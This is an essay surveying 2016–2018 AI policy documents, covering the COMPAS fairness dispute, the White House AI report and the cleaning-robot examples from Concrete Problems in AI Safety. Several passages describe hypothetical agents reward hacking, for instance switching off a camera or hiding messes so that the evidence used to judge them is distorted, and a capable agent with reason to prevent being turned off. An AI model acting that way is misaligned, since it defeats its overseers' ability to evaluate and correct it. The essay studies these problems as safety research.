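# AI Policy Documents of 2016–2018 on Deployed Algorithms and Future Intelligent Agents

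## Two sets of concerns about AI in 2016, and what joining them would mean

Between 2016 and 2018, five very different groups issued documents on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The White House released a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI and gave it a set of tenets. The IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published a long design guide, *Ethically Aligned Design*. Researchers and executives at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles, and the Université de Montréal ran the public consultation behind the Montreal Declaration.

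All five documents deal with deployed algorithms and intelligent agents. Deployed algorithms are systems already in use that score people, rank them or make decisions about them, such as a hiring filter or a scoring tool that helps a court set bail. By 2016 these systems had raised fairness concerns, which covered bias, discrimination, opacity and lack of accountability. Intelligent agents are systems that pursue goals by choosing actions in their environment. The most capable agents the documents discuss did not exist yet, and they raised long-term concerns about whether future, much more capable AI would be safe and whether people would keep control of it.

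A document can cover both subjects without connecting them. A drafting committee can just give each its own paragraph, which is the easy option when the committee includes people from both camps.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Form and length | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Tenets of the Partnership on AI | Consortium of technology companies | Tenets; 8, about a page | Member organisations and the public |
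| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | White House (National Science and Technology Council) | Report; about 50 pages, 23 recommendations | Federal agencies, policymakers and the public |
| December 2016 (version 1) to 2019 (first edition) | *Ethically Aligned Design* | IEEE | Design guide; 136 pages at first, nearly 300 in 2019 | Engineers, designers and policymakers |
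| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Principles; 23, about two pages | AI researchers, companies and funders |
| November 2017 (draft), December 2018 (final) | Montreal Declaration | Université de Montréal | Declaration; 10 principles with sub-principles | Anyone who develops, uses or governs AI |

### A deployed algorithm: the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS was the deployed algorithm that people argued about most in 2016. It is a product of the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* explains that the scores are based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in from criminal records. The questions cover matters such as whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person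 has a right to steal, but they do not include race.

Software then combines the answers into a raw score using fixed weights. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five variables, including age. Nothing in this calculation plans or acts. The raw score is then compared with those of a "norm group" of other offenders, which Northpointe likens to the way insurers rate drivers. In the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general norm group has 7,381 members, and a raw score of 0.3 for general reoffending falls between the cut-points 0.2 and 0.4, which makes it an 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that the person looks riskier than about 70 percent of the norm group, not that they have an 80 percent chance of committing a new crime.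 The same person would get a lower number if the norm group were more violent.

Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin used them at every stage from sentencing to parole. A Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. He had a plea deal for a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high score for future violence, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

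ProPublica obtained the Broward scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people, with medium and high scores taken together as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
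| Arrested again, but scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Scored higher risk, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the top two rows and concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Northpointe's defence rests on the bottom row: a higher-risk label meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), looking back at the dispute, concludes that both were right, and the arithmetic bears this out. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags, FPR, follows from those three:

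$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

In ProPublica's data, the reoffense rate p is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61 percent and FNR of 37 percent for both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova made the general point in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that a score that predicts equally well for two groups will produce unequal errors if the groups reoffend at different rates.

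Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a stronger version using three conditions. Within each group, the proportion of people with a given score who reoffend should match the probability that score assigns. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges as well. Calling for "fairness" in a policy document without choosing a measure therefore does not settle the COMPAS dispute.

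*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that all these figures are based on arrests, which depend on whom the police stop. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points to racial profiling as an influence on arrests. The difference in base rates may therefore partly reflect differences in policing, and arrest data alone cannot separate these from differences in offending.

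The people working on such problems had only recently begun to meet. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) in Montreal in December 2014, a one-day event at a large machine-learning conference. In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they took up a warning from a White House review of "big data" that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. They asked researchers for formal definitions of fairness, models that people could interpret, and ways to test existing systems against a policy. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, attended and wrote about the workshop on the blog mathbabe. In her post, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that as recently as 2011 hardly anyone seemed to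 be thinking about these questions. By 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference, FAT* (2018), with more than 450 people expected to attend.

Government officials listened to a related group. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, a symposium held with the White House in July 2016. It covered the decisions of the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. The AI Now Institute lists the symposium's themes as inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare.

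### An agent with the wrong goal: the cleaning robot

The symposium was one of four workshops that the White House backed that year. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all of them and noticed that speakers insisted only short-term issues deserved attention, yet when discussing their own research they talked about control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) asked Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google to the research company OpenAI, about this apparent contradiction.

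*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out the concerns about agents, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Like many agents, the robot works from an objective function, a formula that awards points for results and gives no weight to anything it leaves out. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI the paper mainly focuses on, the agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn points.

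Suppose a robot earns points for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If going round the vase takes longer, the robot will knock it over. The designer can deduct points for broken vases, but the room also has walls, electrical sockets and people's belongings, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. A more general fix is to deduct points for any change to the room, but the robot then also loses points for changes other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. The designer might instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. This is better, though "nothing" is hard to define for a machine carrying something heavy, since stopping suddenly could itself do damage.

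Amodei and his co-authors call this the problem of negative side effects, and they describe four others with the same robot. If the robot earns points whenever it sees no mess, it can earn them by switching off its camera (reward hacking). It cannot ask the staff about every stray object, so it has to guess which ones are rubbish (scalable oversight). While learning, it might put a wet mop into a socket (safe exploration). If moved from a factory to an office, it might keep using harsh chemicals that suited the factory floor (distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training). Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, described all five as minor issues at the time but important for future systems.

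One of Amodei's examples suggests that they were not all so minor. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the interview with Conn, Amodei attributed this partly to training pictures that showed mostly white people, and he classed it as distributional shift. The error was therefore both racial discrimination and an instance of a general safety problem, and the same research might help with both.

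The paper itself is more cautious. It lists fairness in one line among related problems such as privacy and security, and remarks that "fruitful intersection" is likely. It also suggests that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential to cause harm. That may be reasonable for speech recognition, but it seems less so for COMPAS, which also only made recommendations.

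### From the robot to superintelligence

All the AI in use in 2016 was narrow, meaning it was built for a specific task or area. The 2016 documents treated narrow AI as the only kind that existed. General AI, often called AGI, is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

The cleaning robot helps explain why some people worried about superintelligence, and the argument does not require a malicious machine. If a robot with a bad objective breaks a vase, someone can turn it off and rewrite the objective. A far more capable agent with an equally bad objective could do much more damage, and it would lose points if it were turned off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. Amodei told Conn that when he tried to make sense of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenarios, he saw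 the problems from his own paper in a system more powerful than people. He differed from Bostrom on tactics, because he wanted problems that he could test on real systems now. The general task of making a system's goals and behaviour agree with human values or intentions is called value alignment.

Three organisations did much of the early work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, studied safety problems that might arise in very advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues describe its approach as more philosophical than their own. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied how future systems might learn or carry out human preferences. One of its researchers, Stuart Armstrong, was looking for ways to map humanity's "partially defined values" onto a machine, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future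 of AI* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, focused more on bringing people together.

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists present and a rule against repeating what anyone said without permission. The programme in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists sessions on economics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, on law and ethics, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve themselves could quickly surpass human ability. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind attended. Many leading figures signed an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015), and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research (Future of Life Institute,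 *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

The Puerto Rico meeting and the first FAT/ML workshop were three weeks apart. The Puerto Rico programme has no session on discrimination, and the FAT/ML announcement contains nothing about future agents. A few people could have followed both conversations (Ryan Calo, a law professor, spoke in Puerto Rico about AI and the law), but the two communities began with different worries and had mostly different members. Some AI researchers also thought the long-term worry was a distraction. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People later disagreed about whether "near-term" and "long-term" were good labels.

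### What would count as joining them

Integration here means that what a document says about deployed algorithms depends on or changes what it says about future agents, or the reverse. A document that covers both subjects without stating a connection only lists them side by side. None of the five documents provides a test for telling the two apart. The following four questions are a test devised for this comparison, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

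1. Does the document name a common cause of both problems? One candidate is the gap between what a system measures and what people want. COMPAS predicts arrests, which stand in for crimes, and the robot's camera image stands in for a clean office. But this cause cannot cover everything, because the fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute would still conflict if the data recorded every crime perfectly.

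2. Does it set a common requirement, with real content for both kinds of system? "AI should be beneficial" applies to everything and rules out nothing. "Transparency" is harder to judge. For COMPAS it could mean publishing the weights, which a defence lawyer could then check. An agent that has learned by trial and error may have millions of weights, and publishing them would explain very little, so one word can hide two separate demands.

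3. Does it give a rule for conflicts? The two concerns can compete for money and staff, and sometimes more directly. Publishing how a system works helps the people it scores to challenge it. For a very capable system, the same openness might help someone to misuse it. A document that asks for both openness and caution has to say which gives way.

4. What is the effect of removing one half? If an editor could delete every sentence about future agents and leave the rest untouched, the document was a list.

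A document can do well on one question and badly on another. The fourth question matters most because good phrasing alone cannot satisfy it. If bail scores and superintelligent agents turn out to have little in common, listing the concerns about each is more honest than inventing a link between them.

Authorship is also evidence of whether a document integrates the two sets of concerns. If fairness researchers wrote one chapter and people from the Future of Humanity Institute wrote another, publishing the chapters together shows only that someone compiled them. A passage that both groups drafted and debated is better evidence of integration, but it isn't proof, since a compromise can connect the concerns no more than a list would.

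This invented passage passes: "Bail scores and autonomous agents both fail when the measure they optimise drifts from its purpose. Operators of either must therefore test for that drift and shut down any system that fails the test. If testers are scarce, systems already in use come first." It names a shared cause of failure, requires the same action from operators of both kinds of system, and ranks their claims on scarce testers. The ranking would be pointless if the passage covered only bail scores.

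This invented passage does not join the two sets of concerns: "Algorithms should treat people fairly. Advanced AI should remain under human control." Removing either sentence would not change the meaning of the other.

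## The White House report Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (October 2016)

The White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) about three months before Barack Obama left office. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. Its report covers jobs, drones, weapons and air traffic control. The parts on deployed algorithms and future agents are fairly short: a five-page chapter called "Fairness, Safety, and Governance", half a page on superintelligence, and two pages on how officials might notice that general AI is getting closer.

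### How officials made the report

In May 2016 the White House announced a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology chaired it. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the CIA. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, organised five public workshops with outside partners. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

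| Date and place | Workshop | Main outside partner | Use in the fairness and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May, Seattle | AI, Law, and Governance | University of Washington | Fairness |
| 7 June, Washington, DC | AI for Social Good | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium | Fairness |
| 23 June, Palo Alto | Future of AI: Emerging Topics and Societal Benefit | Stanford University | Not named |
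| 28 June, Pittsburgh | AI Technology, Safety, and Control | Carnegie Mellon University | Safety, plus one argument about fairness |
| 7 July, New York | Social and Economic Impacts of AI (the AI Now symposium) | New York University | Fairness |

There were five workshops, including one in Palo Alto that was part of an entrepreneurship summit. People often mention only four, as does the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The request invited comments on 11 topics, with law and governance first and safety and control third, so officials had separated these two subjects before they read any replies.

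In *Public Input and Next Steps*, Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of 161 responses that September. According to slides from the HPC User Forum, the subcommittee drafted the report from May to September, so it was already writing when the comments came in.

Many of the early responses in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) are only a few lines long. A truck driver asked the government not to fund research that would take away the job. Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind cited ProPublica's article on COMPAS and wanted transparency for every algorithm that filters data for courts or police, but also predicted that better algorithms would make "pre-crime units" possible. Christopher Brouns, who signed himself "Citizen", mentioned *Terminator* and described a machine that understands that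 people can turn it off and does not want them to. Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind were working on a less dramatic version of that problem at the time.

Organisations wrote at more length, and those that discussed superintelligence disagreed sharply. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from their submissions. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce attributed the fear of rogue AI to a belief that machines could become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI worried instead that a system might pursue its programmed goals all too well when people had intended different ones. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, also warned officials against "alarmist narratives".

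There was more agreement on what to do. The Association for the Advancement of AI, a professional society, wrote that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but still asked the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, most of which sceptics could also have supported: overseeing systems when feedback is scarce, building agents that do not resist interruption, preventing reward hacking, and learning what people prefer.

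Google's submission came closest to connecting the two sets of concerns. In it, Andrew Kim wrote that engineering research should supply the solutions. He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example for safety and the work of Moritz Hardt, then at Google, as an example for bias. The subcommittee used the same two examples in its chapter. It may have taken the pairing from Google, but it could also have learned of the paper from Amodei, who spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop.

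### Fairness and safety "at a technical level"

The chapter raises concerns about justice, fairness and accountability when people use AI to make consequential decisions about others, and about safety when they use it to control physical equipment. This division works for bail scores and self-driving cars, but many systems fit neither category. Automated financial trading, which the National Science and Technology Council gives elsewhere in the report as an example of autonomy, involves neither decisions about people nor control of physical equipment.

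The subcommittee then writes that "at a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related". The executive summary explains that practitioners in both fields try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies confidence that unintended failures are unlikely. The chapter gives nearly the same reason but adds a third aim, preventing "intentional discrimination or failure". The two fields therefore mainly share a problem, that a system may do something nobody wanted, and a remedy, gathering evidence beforehand that it probably won't. The chapter's three main examples fit this account to different degrees.

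Hardt's example is a program that separates real names from false ones, as some online services do before they cancel suspicious accounts. People who make up a name often choose an unusual one, so the program may learn to flag any first name that appears only once in its data. The hypothetical figures below show what could happen to a small ethnic group with its own first names.

| Accounts | Number | First name appears once, so flagged | Share flagged |
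|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group, real names | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Minority group, real names | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| False names | 300 | 240 | 80% |

The rule looks useful because 55 percent of the accounts it flags are false, compared with only 3 percent of all accounts, and the program is right about 97.5 percent of accounts overall. But it also flags half of the minority group, even though no programmer was prejudiced and the data represent the population accurately. The minority's names are rare only because the group is small. If it were as large as the majority, its names would repeat and most of the problem would disappear. As a second cause, Hardt noted that programs usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may serve a large group better than a small one even when the sample is fair.

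This fits the subcommittee's reason well, because the harm is unintended and a test would reveal it by reporting errors for each group instead of only overall accuracy. COMPAS, which the chapter says workshop speakers commonly cited, fits less well. The dispute over it was about which errors a fair score may make, and more testing cannot settle that. The link "at a technical level" therefore covers the mistakes that make a system unfair, but not disagreements about what the system should do.

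Google's "gorilla" photo error is probably the best example of the link. The chapter discusses it under fairness, although captioning a photo is hardly a consequential decision about a person. The software had labeled a high percentage of photos correctly in testing, but the test didn't account for how one rare mistake could be far worse than thousands of ordinary ones. The model had no concept of race or of the history that made the label so offensive. The subcommittee suggests specifically testing how the software labels faces and having people check the results.

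The report's discussion of self-driving cars contains almost the same lesson. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly can still be too dangerous if it mishandles rare situations. In both cases, an average hides the failures that matter most. The subcommittee could have proposed a rule for both fairness and safety, such as requiring developers to test separately for rare and serious failures, but it never connected the two examples.

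In the fairness part of the chapter, the subcommittee used one argument from the safety workshop in Pittsburgh. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, had said there that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to rule out bad outcomes by inspecting them, so developers should write a long list of possible bad outcomes and build a test for each. His advice appears just before the discussion of the photo error.

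The cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears two pages later. Moore's advice is hard to apply to it, because nobody can list everything the robot might damage. A list may be good enough for a captioning program, since its outputs are labels and a tester can look for the worst ones. The chapter does not comment on the tension between Moore's advice and the robot example.

Reward hacking makes the robot harder to test than Hardt's program, which can't interfere when a tester feeds it names and counts the errors. The robot might cover a mess with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. Its behaviour would then affect the evidence people use to judge it. "Justified confidence" therefore requires more than a larger test, because the designers also have to know that the agent's good results come from doing the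 job. The first half of the subcommittee's reason holds, since all five of the robot's problems involve unintended behaviour. The second half holds in that both systems need evidence, but producing that evidence takes quite different work.

The link is real but very broad, since engineers who build bridges and power plants also try to avoid unintended failures. The subcommittee recommends that AI developers learn from these engineers.

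### The argument about superintelligence

The chapter on fairness and safety does not discuss superintelligence. That discussion comes earlier, in an introductory section on the state of AI, and it concludes that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The council gives its reasoning in a few sentences. Written out with the missing steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
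2. The best way to prepare for the long-term risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. The government should do those things even if the fears about superintelligence are unjustified.
4. If general AI does come closer, officials will notice in time to change course.
5. So in the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
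6. So the fears should not be the main driver of AI policy.

The council states steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. Steps 3 and 4 are implicit, although the recommendations on milestones make little sense without step 4. Obama stated step 4 explicitly in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He saw "some prudence" in having benchmarks for general intelligence, and thought that if it developed over three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do.

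In 2016 there was decent evidence for step 5, some of it from people who took the fears seriously. MIRI existed because its staff believed advanced AI could be disastrous, yet Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" and asked for technical research instead. If the people most worried about superintelligence wanted much the same things as everyone else, the council could reasonably say the disagreement made little difference for now.

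Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Fixing security holes is worthwhile whatever happens in 2050, but research on how to confine a self-improving machine is hard to justify for someone certain that no such machine will ever exist. It makes sense only as insurance against the possibility that one will. Step 5 allows for this difference only through the word "almost". Step 2 also omits fairness from the current risks it says the government should address to prepare for later ones, listing only security, privacy and safety. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that auditing a hiring filter helps with superintelligence, or that work on superintelligence helps with auditing a hiring filter.

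Everything else depends on the first step. Suppose general AI arrives in year *T* and the government needs *L* years to prepare, for example to pass laws and hire people who can inspect the most capable systems. It then has to begin by *T* − *L*. If *T* is 2036 and *L* is ten years, officials could wait until 2026. If *T* is 2029, they needed to begin in 2019, which was well within the "near-to-medium term" of a report from 2016. With less time, a government that believed the fears would want a very different policy from one that dismissed them. It would want, for example, mandatory reporting by laboratories or limits on what they may build.

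The report gives mixed evidence for its cover letter's forecast that human-level machine intelligence is "very unlikely" within 20 years. The main text says the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" is that general AI is at least decades away. The research plan published alongside it more cautiously reports "no general consensus", though most researchers believed general AI was decades off. A footnote in the main report gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. The subcommittee also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone with that view could call it "very unlikely" by 2036 only if they expected most of that probability to fall between 2036 and 2040.

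Another footnote cites a review finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This undermines confident predictions in both directions, including the one the council's argument relies on.

Ten years later, several prominent researchers expect general AI soon. *The Free Press Journal* reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the council's definition. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,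 the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

These are forecasts too, and the 20 years in the cover letter do not end until 2036, so that forecast may still prove right. But the council's argument depended on general AI being so clearly distant that policy could ignore the timing, and that is no longer true. Anyone who repeated the claim about "almost exactly the same policies" in late 2026 would have to defend it without that premise.

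### What the recommendations ask for

The chapters could leave the connection vague, but the recommendations name who should do what. Seven of the 23 matter most here.

| No. | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The subcommittee | Monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and keep the list of milestones current |
| 11 | The government | Monitor AI in other countries, especially milestones |
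| 12 | Industry | Keep the government informed of progress, including milestones that may come soon |
| 13 | The government | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research |
| 16 | Federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals | Take extra care that the systems work and are fair, based on verification and validation |
| 17 | Federal agencies that fund such systems for state and local governments | Review grant terms so that the systems are transparent enough and have evidence of efficacy and fairness behind them |
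| 19 | AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies | Work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering |

Recommendation 17 has the most force because it applies to federal grants. A county that wanted a grant for a risk score might have had to show evidence that the score was fair, though a county that paid for its own would have been unaffected. Recommendation 16 covers the federal government's own systems, but "extra care" is an easy standard to meet, and neither recommendation defines a measure of fairness. An agency could satisfy both with the evidence that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

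For safety, recommendation 19 asks nothing of the government at all. It leaves the work to professionals and their societies. (The government had firmer plans for vehicles and drones, where the Department of Transportation already had legal powers, and recommendations 7 to 9 deal with those.)

Recommendation 13 uses "long-term" to describe research that may take many years to produce results. Private companies tend to neglect this research because they cannot keep all the benefits. The term does not refer to research on long-term risks. The supporting pages are about economic growth and quote Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Money spent under this recommendation could bring general AI closer without making it any safer. The superintelligence argument relies on research into how to manage advanced systems, and none of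 the 23 recommendations explicitly calls for that research.

Officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching, and the milestones come from their answers. Some researchers would look for success at broader and messier tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others would look for one method that could replace several specialised ones. A third group named particular technical hurdles, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The subcommittee's example is a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. General-purpose language models have since learned to do all of these tasks.

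Recommendations 10 to 12 do not specify what should happen when someone reports a milestone. The executive summary says early warning matters in case events abroad "require changes in U.S. policy", but no recommendation ties any milestone to a specific policy change. Recommendation 12 also depends on companies volunteering information, and the subcommittee noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

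### The companion research plan

A second volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), covers the safety research missing from the report. A separate task force chaired by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm wrote it. The government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research, and the plan sets out seven strategies for federal research. Strategy 3 covers ethical, legal and social questions, including fairness, and Strategy 4 covers safety and security.

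Strategy 4 is much more specific about advanced AI than anything in the main report. It ends with a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which concerns systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The task force asks for four lines of research:

- designs that check whether a system still behaves as its makers originally intended
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
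- methods by which a system can infer what its users want
- frameworks of values that provably survive the system's changes to itself

The plan also mixes the two sets of concerns in ways the main report does not. Strategy 3 opens its discussion of ethics by quoting the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities, then turns first to "fairness, transparency, and accountability-by-design." It also describes a design in which one program does the work and a second judges whether each action is legal and ethical. The first item on the Strategy 4 list applies a similar idea to self-modifying machines. A researcher could plausibly study both at once, though the task force does not suggest it.

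In Strategy 4, the task force lists goal misspecification as a cause of unsafe behaviour. Programmers find it hard to translate human goals into instructions, so the machine's goals may differ from the ones they intended. This description would also fit COMPAS, which used arrests as a proxy for crimes, but the task force applied it only to safety. It also declined to rank its strategies, noting that their order did not indicate priority. An agency with money for one project therefore had no guidance on whether to study biased data or self-modifying machines.

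The next administration updated this volume in June 2019, keeping most of it and adding an eighth strategy on partnerships between government and business, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington.

### Reception and the fate of the monitoring

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable", even though the council had advised that MIRI's main concern should have little effect on policy. MIRI was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject seriously at all, and hoped that a deeper conversation among researchers would follow.

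EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a one-paragraph notice with neither praise nor criticism. It quotes the line from the report's conclusion that AI systems should be governable, "open, transparent, and understandable", and mentions EPIC's campaign for algorithmic transparency and its lawsuits over drones and cars. It does not mention superintelligence. One paragraph from one group is weak evidence of what civil-liberties organisations thought, but its focus differs from that of MIRI's summary, which covers general AI, forecasting and the cleaning robot and leaves out risk scores and hiring. Each group could focus on the part of the report that concerned it and pass over the other without misreading anything.

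Quartz reported that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not seeking broad regulation of AI. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo responded more sharply that same week, arguing in *Nature* that researchers had no agreed way to study how AI affects the people already living with it.

The subcommittee that was supposed to watch for milestones still existed after the Obama administration ended. *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists it in autumn 2018 beside a newer Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The listing doesn't show that the subcommittee kept a list of milestones or briefed anyone about them. Recommendation 10 asked it only to "consider" reporting to the public, so private briefings could have continued for years without outsiders knowing, or could equally have stopped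 in January 2017. Monitoring whose results the public cannot see is weak support for an argument that depends on seeing general AI coming.

### The four questions applied to the report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes problems of fairness and safety to a common cause. Both arise when systems behave in ways their developers neither intended nor foresaw, partly because the developers do not fully understand them. This explains the misjudged names, the photo error and the robot, but not the dispute over COMPAS. The council does not apply this explanation to superintelligence, although the research plan's idea of goal misspecification would have allowed it to.

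The report partly sets a common requirement for deployed algorithms and future agents. The best candidate is a pair of engineering terms in recommendation 16, verification and validation. The research plan defines verification as showing that a system meets its formal specification, and validation as showing that it meets its users' needs. For a bail score, verification would check that the software adds up the answers correctly, and validation would check that the result is useful to a court. For the robot, verification would check that it earns points as designed, and validation would check that the office is clean and the vase intact. Both terms are meaningful for both systems, but the council requires verification and validation only for decisions about individuals. Recommendation 18 is the only one that puts both subjects into a single task. It calls for universities to teach ethics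 together with security, privacy and safety, but a university could satisfy it with as little as two lectures in the same course.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives one rule for conflicts between priorities, which is that present risks come first and superintelligence should not drive policy. It says much less about how to weigh openness against caution. The conclusion asks for systems that are both governable and open, but does not address whether the two might conflict. The pages on fairness allow a developer to publish enough for the public to judge the risk of bias while keeping other details private, but the reasons given are trade secrets and privacy, not the danger of misuse.

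If the passages on general AI and superintelligence were removed from the report, recommendations 16, 17 and 19 would stay the same word for word. Recommendations 10 to 12 would need only light editing, because the government would still have economic and military reasons to monitor AI. The council more or less predicts that policy would hardly change when it writes of "almost exactly the same policies". It argues, with reasons, that for the time being the long-term concerns should make almost no difference to the near-term ones.

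## The Partnership on AI and its tenets (September 2016)

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society on 28 September 2016, about two weeks before the White House published its report. The companies wanted to explain AI to the public and work out best practices, and said they did not intend to lobby. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, suspected that they also wanted to calm public fears. Parloff considered the fear of losing jobs rational, but the fear of runaway superintelligence irrational or at least premature.

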